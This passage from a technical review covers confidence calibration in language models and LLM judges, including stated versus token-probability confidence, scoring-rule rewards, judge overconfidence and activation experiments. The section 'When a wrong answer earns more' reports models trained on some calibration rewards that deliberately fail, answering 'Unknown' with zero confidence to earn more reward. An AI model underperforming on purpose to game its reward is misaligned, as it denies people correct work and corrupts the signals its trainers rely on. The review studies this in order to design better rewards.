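Despite better calibration than the alternatives, these models were still overconfident, and later models are too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which on average stated a confidence of 0.91 for their correct answers and 0.81 for their wrong ones. When Li and colleagues asked the larger GPT-4o to rate its own answers, it had an ECE of 0.26 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its AUROC averaged 0.59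 over five datasets.

Training a model only to be right can leave it completely certain of its answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the standard right-or-wrong reward on a version of HotpotQA with some relevant paragraphs removed, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37, an apparent improvement in both accuracy and calibration.

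Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the values expected from a model that is right 63% of the time and always states a confidence of 1. On six unfamiliar datasets, accuracy was 53.9%, ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, and AUROC was again 0.50, which also matches a model that always states a confidence of 1. The fall in ECE therefore came from the rise in accuracy, and the stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

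A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. It scores a lucky guess the same as an answer the model knows, and a wrong answer no lower than an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more or less accurate.

### Why the two signals have no fixed ranking

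Findings differ on whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang show that the same model, giving the same answers, can support either conclusion.

Each of the five models answered questions from four datasets and stated a probability for each answer, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then kept the answers, stated probabilities and marks fixed, and varied how they computed the token score. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it measures how likely the model was to write an answer such as "Paris". This differs from the probability a judge assigns to "Yes" when asked whether "Paris" is correct.

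A token's probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang computed the score for the same answers after several prompts. The average AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 throughout.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
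| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers much better than the token score after the bare question, but the token score ranks them better after the original prompt. Most of the change comes from the instruction to give a short guess, and asking for a probability as well makes little difference to the ranking. The instruction probably matters because, after the bare question, the probability is spread over many ways of phrasing a reply, so a short answer can score low even when the model's confidence in it is high. Kim and Kang don't attribute the change to any single part of the prompt.

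Changing the prompt affects calibration just as much. The difference in ECE between the two signals changed by an average of 0.287 between the bare question and the original prompt, almost as much as its initial average size of 0.304. The better-calibrated signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the confidence intervals supported a clear winner under both prompts. The better-ranking signal also changed in 8.

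The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Scores are better calibrated when they are closer to the model's actual accuracy, so which prompt gave the lower ECE depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in none of the ten combinations with accuracy below 50% and in eight of the ten above 50%.

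Kim and Kang varied three other choices:

- **The marking rule.** Requiring an exact match with the reference, instead of accepting answers that contain it, moved the ECE difference by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Stricter marking lowers measured accuracy. After the bare question this brings accuracy closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated ones, while after the original prompt both signals are already too high.
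- **How to combine tokens.** Using only the first token's probability moved the difference by 0.05 to 0.06.
- **How to estimate ECE.** Changing the estimator moved it by 0.027 at most, on average.

Which signal is better calibrated therefore depends on the prompt, the marking rule and the way a study combines token probabilities. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that compare such signals. Nine of the 15 methods in those studies used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six used one that did, which may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

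The effect also appeared in four larger models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer. In that format, the ECE difference moved by 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 without one unusual model. A judge that replies "Yes" or "No" is closer to the lettered format than to free text, so its token probability may be more stable, but Kim and Kang did not test this.

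Their results also show that recalibration depends on the prompt. When they fitted a correction curve to token scores from the original prompt and applied it to scores from the bare question, the Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a curve fitted to the bare question. In the other direction, it was 0.149 worse. A developer who rewords a judge's prompt should therefore fit the curve again.

### Training a model to state its confidence

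Researchers have used proper scoring rules in several ways to train models to state better probabilities.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score. A model answers a question and then states a confidence *q*. Its reward is log *q* if the answer is right and log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.9 earns −0.76. The method trains only the confidence, not the answer, and keeps *q* slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

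Before training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B mostly rated its confidence in its answers at 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards it used a wider range. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations was equally well calibrated but ranked the answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.86 for the trained model's stated confidence.

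RLCR, described earlier, is Damani and colleagues' method, and it trains the answer and the confidence together. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*², and *p*² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

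On the modified HotpotQA, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing one. On mathematics problems the improvement was smaller, with ECE falling from 0.26 to 0.10.

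Li and colleagues' ConfTuner trains a model without reinforcement learning by minimising the probability-weighted squared error described earlier, which they call the tokenised Brier score. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four GPUs. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The table compares the three methods on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Each pair of numbers gives the result without the method and then with it. For RLCR, "without" means the same training with only the correctness reward. The unfamiliar figures are averages over two datasets for Rewarding Doubt, six for RLCR and four for ConfTuner.

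| | Rewarding Doubt (Llama-3-8B) | RLCR (Qwen2.5-7B) | ConfTuner (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | TriviaQA | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
| ECE, familiar | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.48 → 0.04 |
| ECE, unfamiliar | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| AUROC, familiar | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.66 |

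Calibration is close to perfect on familiar questions and much weaker on unfamiliar ones. On average, all three methods still improve both measures on unfamiliar questions, but there are some failures. Rewarding Doubt cut ECE from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but left it at about 0.29 on common-sense questions. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model often assigned confidences totaling more than 1 to contradictory answers to the same question.

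More training for calibration can also reduce accuracy. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate written analyses of uncertainty and then applied RLCR. This gave the best calibration on unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy on those datasets fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8%. They suggest that the imitation stage erased some of the model's earlier learning.

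*Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to several answers at once and averages the squared error over them. When the model made three diagnoses per medical case, an average of 0.77 were correct, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from an ordinary RLCR model. However, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A reward that depends on confidence can give a model more for failing on purpose than for trying. If the reward is the negative Brier score alone and the model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its best honest attempt earns −0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. RLCR removes this incentive because an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, where *p* is the model's chance of being correct, and this is never below zero. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem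 by not training the answers.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards avoid encouraging a model to fail on purpose, and compared them in training. Doubling the Brier penalty means an honest attempt earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. If the logarithmic score is added to the correctness reward instead, failing on purpose earns more than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below about 0.65. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on their modified version of HotpotQA.

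| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses are largest on hard questions, where *p* is low, as expected from the arithmetic. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the ordinary HotpotQA, with all the paragraphs present, but on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy from around 40–50% to almost zero.

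A reward can lower a model's accuracy even if, in theory, the model never gains by failing. Tan and colleagues designed such a reward by mixing the Brier and logarithmic scores, and on DeepMath-103K it lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%. They also designed rewards with the same property that penalise overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, and the trained models' errors generally shifted in the expected direction. Their main tests use the same datasets as the training, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

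All these methods need marked answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as judge could supply the marks where no answer key exists. As with soft labels, the model being trained would then learn to predict the judge's opinion.

### From a model's own answers to another model's

A model can be perfectly calibrated about its own answers and still be useless for judging a student's answers. For example, a model might get 90% of geography questions right and state 0.9 for every geography question. If a weaker student gets 40% of the same questions right, the model still states 0.9 for each of the student's answers, which is 0.5 too high on average. Like Judge B earlier, it also gives all the student's attempts at a question the same score.

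Models' stated confidence depends on the answer they are given, but it only weakly separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang replaced the models' own answers with supplied ones and asked for the probability again. The models gave answers taken from unrelated questions 0.18 on average, so they rejected obvious nonsense. But they rated a correct reference answer only 0.056 higher on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer received a higher number in 32% of pairs, the same number in 46% and a lower one in 22%. With ties counted as half, stated confidence identified the correct answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

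Confidence depended more on how a correct answer was worded than on whether an answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, the plausible wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the right one.

On questions a model had answered incorrectly, it also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompts didn't identify who had written the supplied answers, so this may reflect what the models believe rather than a preference for their own text. A judge with the same tendency would overrate a student that shares its misconceptions. Kim and Kang tested short factual answers without any reasoning beforehand, and a stronger judge that works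 through a proof may do better.

A model can learn to rate another model's answers if it trains on them. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4o's answers to HotpotQA questions, which had been graded for correctness. On four datasets not used in training, its average ECE for GPT-4o's answers was 0.09, compared with 0.14 when GPT-4o rated itself. Its average AUROC was only 0.60, compared with GPT-4o's 0.57, so it improved on GPT-4o's calibration more than on its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating any such check on answers from the same source as those it will rate.

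## Measurements of judges scoring other models' answers

Judges tend to be overconfident about other models' answers, just as models are about their own. In most direct comparisons on chat models, the probabilities a judge writes are better calibrated than its token probabilities. Both signals are much weaker at ranking several answers to the same question, and training depends mostly on that ranking.

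### Five ways to get a graded score

A judge can state its confidence as a probability, or it can give a one-word verdict and a developer can read the probability it assigned to the token "Yes". Three other methods combine or replace these signals.

G-Eval, a method from 2023, produces an expected grade. It addresses a problem with written grades, which is that judges give most texts the same few whole numbers. As Hsiao describes it, the procedure is:

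1. The judge receives a text, a criterion such as relevance and a scale such as 1 to 5, and writes a grade.
2. The program reads the probability that the judge gave to each possible grade at that position.
3. The program multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a judge writes "4" for two summaries. For the first, its probabilities for grades 3, 4 and 5 are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so the expected grade is 3.80. For the second, they are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, so the expected grade is 4.35, which places the second summary higher. An expected grade is still a grade, not a probability. Hsiao cites a 2025 study by Wang, Zhang and Choi in which scores of this kind did better than written grades, whether the judge saw one answer, two or a longer list.

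The same idea works for a written confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) weight each possible digit by its token probability. If a model writes "95", they multiply the expected tens digit by ten and add the expected units digit. For example, if the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 or 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 (0.7), 8 (0.1) or 0 (0.2), the score is 88 + 4.3 = 92.3.

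This formula is approximate because the units probabilities depend on the tens digit the model actually wrote. A model that gives 85 and 90 equal probability has an expected confidence of 87.5, but if it writes "90", the formula gives 85 for the tens and 0 for the units, a total of 85. Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation would use conditional probabilities.

A *linear probe* uses the judge's activations instead of the text or the token probabilities. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers pass on as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results. To fit the weights, the developer needs a set of the judge's verdicts labeled as right or wrong.

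A probe needs the judge's activations, so it works only with models that the developer can run. G-Eval and digit weighting need token probabilities, which some closed models withhold. Hsiao records that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 returned no token probabilities, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them for up to twenty candidate tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five candidates, which can be just enough for a scale of 1 to 5 but are too few for a scale of 0 to 100. Hsiao's list ends with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so developers who use a later model need to check what its provider offers.

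### Overconfidence on hard pairs

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is right and the other contains a subtle error. Each judge chose an answer and stated its confidence in the choice. For eight of the judges, the paper also gives results for the token probability of the chosen option divided by the combined probability of both options.

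| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.327 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.362 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.474 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.570 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.646 |

Stated confidence had the lower error for six of the eight judges, but most of the errors are large on both measures. If a judge is overconfident throughout its range, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that sum, all eight judges stated an average confidence of between 0.84 and 0.95, even though their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. The differences in ECE therefore mostly reflect how often each judge was right. (Guessing would give 50%, so the lowest accuracies may partly reflect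 how the researchers marked the replies.)

Combining judges by majority vote helped, reaching 80% accuracy with an ECE of 0.108. Tian, Han and colleagues also gave one model the choices and explanations of several judges and asked it to decide. In that role, Qwen3-235B reached 86% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064, compared with 77% and 0.118 when judging alone. GPT-4o gained no accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.393 to 0.441.

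These numbers measure how confident a judge is when it chooses between two answers. A judge that supplies a reward usually has to score each answer separately, and it may be more or less overconfident when it does.

### Why a token probability may come too late

Many judges write an analysis before their verdict, which changes what the verdict's token probability measures. Once a judge has written that the third step of a proof divides by zero, the word "No" is almost certain to follow. Its probability then reflects how well the verdict fits the analysis and leaves out the uncertainty over which analysis the judge would write.

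Suppose a judge writes a favourable analysis of a proof in seven attempts out of ten, and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other three, it criticises the proof and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01. The average probability of "Yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but a developer who reads a single attempt sees either 0.99 or 0.01.

In *VERDI* (2026), judges analysed evidence, gave a verdict and returned everything in a structured format. On a set of summaries and a set of factual claims, between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, which the paper links to the structured format. Scores this close together would be of little use as a reward.

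None of these studies compared a judge's token probabilities before and after the same analysis, so the argument rests mainly on how language models generate text. Token probabilities can also be extreme when the judge hasn't written an analysis first. Tian, Han and colleagues' published prompts ask for the choice before the explanation, yet the ECE of GPT-4.1's token probabilities is consistent with an average of about 0.98. Training on human preferences may explain this, because it makes token probabilities more extreme.

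Writing an analysis before answering doesn't always make a model's token probabilities extreme. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length first, and its token probabilities had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table.

### Telling a judge that it is overconfident

Hsiao set out to improve the written number through the prompt alone. The study covers 18 models and three datasets:

- **AggreFact:** the judge decides whether a source text supports a claim. Hsiao used nine tasks with 300 examples each and ran them on ten closed models.
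- **SummEval:** experts rated 17 summaries of each of 100 documents for consistency, coherence and relevance.
- **HelpSteer2:** crowd workers rated chatbot replies, of which Hsiao used 800.

The baseline prompt asks for the verdict and confidence described earlier and includes a guide to the scale. A score of 95 or more means "absolutely certain", for example, and 45 to 54 means "uncertain".

The full prompt adds a warning and a debate. The warning begins, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and tells the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong. In the debate, the judge argues for "True", then for "False", then decides, all in one reply.

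The table gives the AggreFact results, with the baseline prompt first and the full prompt second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims. Spread measures how evenly the judge's probabilities cover the range from 0 to 1, where 100% is perfectly even.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% → 80.2% | 0.080 → 0.041 | 66% → 89% |
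| o1 | 80.6% → 79.2% | 0.110 → 0.058 | 49% → 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% → 79.3% | 0.112 → 0.044 | 54% → 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% → 80.1% | 0.084 → 0.059 | 71% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% → 78.0% | 0.177 → 0.135 | 46% → 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% → 83.0% | 0.097 → 0.076 | 67% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% → 81.9% | 0.127 → 0.091 | 67% → 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.0% | 0.091 → 0.033 | 76% → 90% |
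| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% → 82.7% | 0.102 → 0.081 | 82% → 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% → 83.0% | 0.131 → 0.112 | 53% → 64% |

The full prompt improved calibration and spread for every judge. It lowered the Brier score in 67 of the 90 combinations of judge and task, and did not raise it by a statistically significant amount in any of them.

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. The warning alone lowered ECE by an average of 0.045 for the first five judges in the table and 0.036 for the last five, while the debate alone changed ECE by at most 0.002. When Hsiao removed the warning from the full prompt, GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.109. The debate mainly widened the spread. Combining the warning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead of the debate narrowed the spread for eight of the ten judges. Hsiao attributes this to such reasoning producing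 arguments for one side.

The overconfidence warning is the same regardless of the judge's record, so it may work much like an instruction to write lower numbers. It also says that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers "False", and that the claim is often true under a valid reading. This could make the judge more lenient towards wrong answers, which would be a problem if a student model is trained on its scores.

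Hsiao's case for newer models rests on accuracy. The full prompt cost the five older judges 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy on average, while the five newer ones gained 0.7 points. (Hsiao calls the groups pre-2025 and post-2025, although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in the older group, came out in 2025.)

The newer judges were not consistently better calibrated. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.127 against 0.080 for GPT-4o, although their balanced accuracy was identical. ECE also rose with each new version of Claude Sonnet, from 0.084 to 0.091 to 0.102, but it fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 and from the older Gemini model to the newer one. It averaged 0.113 for the older group and 0.110 for the newer group. With the full prompt, the older group did slightly better, at 0.067 against 0.079. A developer who upgrades a judge therefore has to measure its calibration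 again.

Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval, which uses token probabilities, on only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each SummEval document, Hsiao measured how closely each method's ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ranking. The match improved steadily from one model to the next for stated confidence but rose and fell for G-Eval. Hsiao also measured how much the match depended on agreement among the experts. This dependence was weaker for G-Eval with the two older models and weaker for stated confidence with the two newer ones.

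This comparison is relevant to training because it ranks texts written for the same prompt. However, it doesn't compare the calibration of the two methods, and the judge gives a grade under G-Eval but a verdict under the other prompts. Hsiao also left out mathematics and code, arguing that exact checkers serve them better, and didn't train a student model on the scores.

### Choosing among answers to one question

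In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes several answers and a judge picks one. This involves no training, but the judge has to compare answers to the same question, as GRPO also requires. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation. The reference scores came from an earlier data release, and Landesberg treats them as an imperfect stand-in for quality.

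GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, so a judge could raise its overall correlation by recognising which prompts tended to get good answers. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would achieve.

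Easy comparisons can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the improvement rose to 67% of the maximum, but the judge was no better at separating the original four answers.

The result was similar on mathematics, where the reference was whether the answer was right. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem, and the judge's choices achieved 30% of the possible improvement.

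Judges differed widely. On 500 of the chat prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 48%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 24% and Llama-3.3-70B 19%. GPT-5 achieved 80% in a pilot on 40 prompts, so its 21% result is not a fixed property of that model.

Recalibrating the scores with a fitted curve that preserved their order did not improve these choices. On average across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by 23% but lowered the share of the possible improvement achieved by 0.3 percentage points.

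### Round numbers and ties

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found stronger clustering when models classified texts and stated their confidence in their own labels. On SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, Qwen3-32B used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95. The ties also made it hard to compare methods of estimating confidence. The researchers ranked the methods by the accuracy of the remaining answers as they discarded the least confident ones. Agreement among repeated samples ranked first or last, depending on how they drew the accuracy curve between tied scores.

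A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare pairs of answers directly, it chose the better one in 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally but that had different reference scores. However, comparing pairs did worse than scoring answers separately in two much smaller tests of choosing among four answers. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 69% of the possible improvement when it compared every pair, against 80% with separate scores. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% with comparisons and 26% with separate scores.

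Developers can also break ties by averaging several scores for each answer. Averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48% to 51%. Digit weighting separates tied scores without extra replies. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, it raised the area under the accuracy curve by 2.3 points over the plain written number. Those tests covered two models and four classification datasets, none of which involved judging another model's answers.

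### Stated and token probabilities on the same pairs

In a smaller test on 490 pairs, Landesberg compared the judge's written probability that answer A was better than answer B with the probability the program computed from the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The table groups the pairs by predicted probability and gives each group's mean prediction, followed by how often A was better.

| Range of predictions | Stated probability | Token probability |
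|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17, actual 0.12 | 0.03, actual 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29, actual 0.41 | 0.31, actual 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43, actual 0.53 | 0.50, actual 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69, actual 0.46 | 0.69, actual 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88, actual 0.76 | 0.98, actual 0.61 |

The mean error over the five ranges was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities fell in the lowest and highest ranges. Where the token probabilities for A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time.

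Unlike ECE, these means weight each range equally. Equal weighting probably didn't create the gap, since the errors were 0.29 and 0.37 in the two outer ranges, where most token probabilities fell.

The stated probabilities also ranked the pairs better. The share of pairs in which A was better rose from 12% in the lowest range to 76% in the highest for stated probabilities, but only from 31% to 61% for token probabilities. Neither method was reliable in the middle ranges. When the judge stated a probability of around 0.69, A was better in fewer than half of the pairs.

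The exact errors are uncertain because there are only 490 pairs and the paper doesn't give a count for each range. It also doesn't name the judge it used for these pairs, so the result can't be tied to a particular generation of models.

### Reading confidence from activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate whether a judge's verdict was right. The judges compared two answers, reasoned about them and described their uncertainty before giving the verdict. Each probe took the activations at the last token as input, usually from a middle layer. The researchers fitted the probes by minimising the Brier score on PPE, a dataset with 12,700 pairs that test correctness and 10,200 that record human preferences.

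The table gives results for three of the eight judges. J1 is a family of models that Meta trained to reason before judging. Neither JudgeBench nor RewardBench, a set of mostly easier comparisons, was used to fit the probes.

| | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | J1 Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on PPE correctness, stated → probe | 0.131 → 0.025 | 0.108 → 0.028 | 0.074 → 0.018 |
| ECE on JudgeBench, stated → probe | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.155 → 0.074 |
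| ECE on RewardBench, stated → probe | 0.045 → 0.067 | 0.027 → 0.106 | 0.078 → 0.140 |
| AUROC on JudgeBench, token probability | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.596 |
| AUROC on JudgeBench, stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.692 | 0.620 |
| AUROC on JudgeBench, probe | 0.581 | 0.712 | 0.632 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence on the kind of data the probes were fitted to. They were also better calibrated on JudgeBench, but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to the judges' high accuracy there, which made their high stated confidence roughly appropriate, while the probes' estimates remained conservative.

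The probes ranked verdicts hardly any better than stated confidence did, raising AUROC by between 0.001 and 0.020 for these three judges. A probe may therefore help a developer who discards verdicts when confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but it helps much less when training compares answers with each other. Fitting a probe also requires verdicts whose correctness is known, and the developer may have to refit it whenever the judge changes.

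Asking a judge the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agree takes about ten times as much compute as using a probe. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, this method was usually less well calibrated than the probe, and for the Llama judges it was often more overconfident than a single stated confidence score.

### Why the studies disagree

A judge's expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on how hard the task is. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.393 on JudgeBench, where it was right half the time, and 0.080 on AggreFact, where its balanced accuracy was 81%. GPT-4.1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on JudgeBench but worse on AggreFact. The prompts also differed between the two benchmarks, so the task may not explain all of these differences in calibration.

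The evidence for G-Eval comes mainly from grading the quality of text. A judge may split its probability between a 3 and a 4 for a summary, and the probability-weighted average score reflects that uncertainty. On a right-or-wrong question, the token probability is often close to 0 or 1, so averaging changes the score little.

Model generation explains less than Hsiao's results might suggest. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Hsiao found that G-Eval was less affected by expert disagreement, but Tian, Han and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in the same two models. Both findings can be true because they concern different properties.

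Differences in protocol may matter as much as the choice of signal. Hsiao and Landesberg used different prompts for the two signals, so their comparisons don't separate the effect of the question from the effect of how they read the answer. Kim and Kang avoided part of this problem by requiring both scores to refer to the same answer, but still found that the text before the answer could reverse the result. A developer choosing a reward signal would need to test both with the exact training prompt, on several answers to each question, and check how well each signal ranks the answers.

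## Experiments on how a stated confidence is produced

When a model writes "0.9", it might be restating the probabilities with which it wrote its answer, or it might have assessed the answer separately. The number might also reflect something other than correctness, such as how likely the model is to stick with its answer. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing a model's activations and seeing how the number changes. In all the experiments below, models rated their own answers, or answers presented to them as their own, so the results apply only indirectly to a judge that rates another model's answers.

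### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google, answer trivia questions. They then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to grade its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had to reply with only the grade, without reasoning. It answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its grades separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

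The experiments focus on the line break after the answer. A language model processes text in order, and each position can draw only on the text before it. At the line break, the model has seen the question and the answer but not the request for a grade. Any confidence signal there must have formed without that request. (The prompt did open by saying that the model would see an answer it had given before, which may have hinted that an evaluation would follow.)

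The researchers first tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with very high grades, subtracted the average for 25 with very low grades, and added the difference at a single position. Adding it at the line break raised the grade and subtracting it lowered the grade, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering one position after the line break had no effect. Steering at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its grade, worked best in later layers, 30 to 35.

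The *patching* experiment replaced the answer with an average over other answers, which removed the model's information about what it was rating. High grades fell to the lowest one. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in one layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next position recovered none.

When the researchers copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the grade fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the opposite direction raised the grade. Copying between two questions with similar grades had no such effect, so the activation carried information about confidence and the copying was not just disrupting the model.

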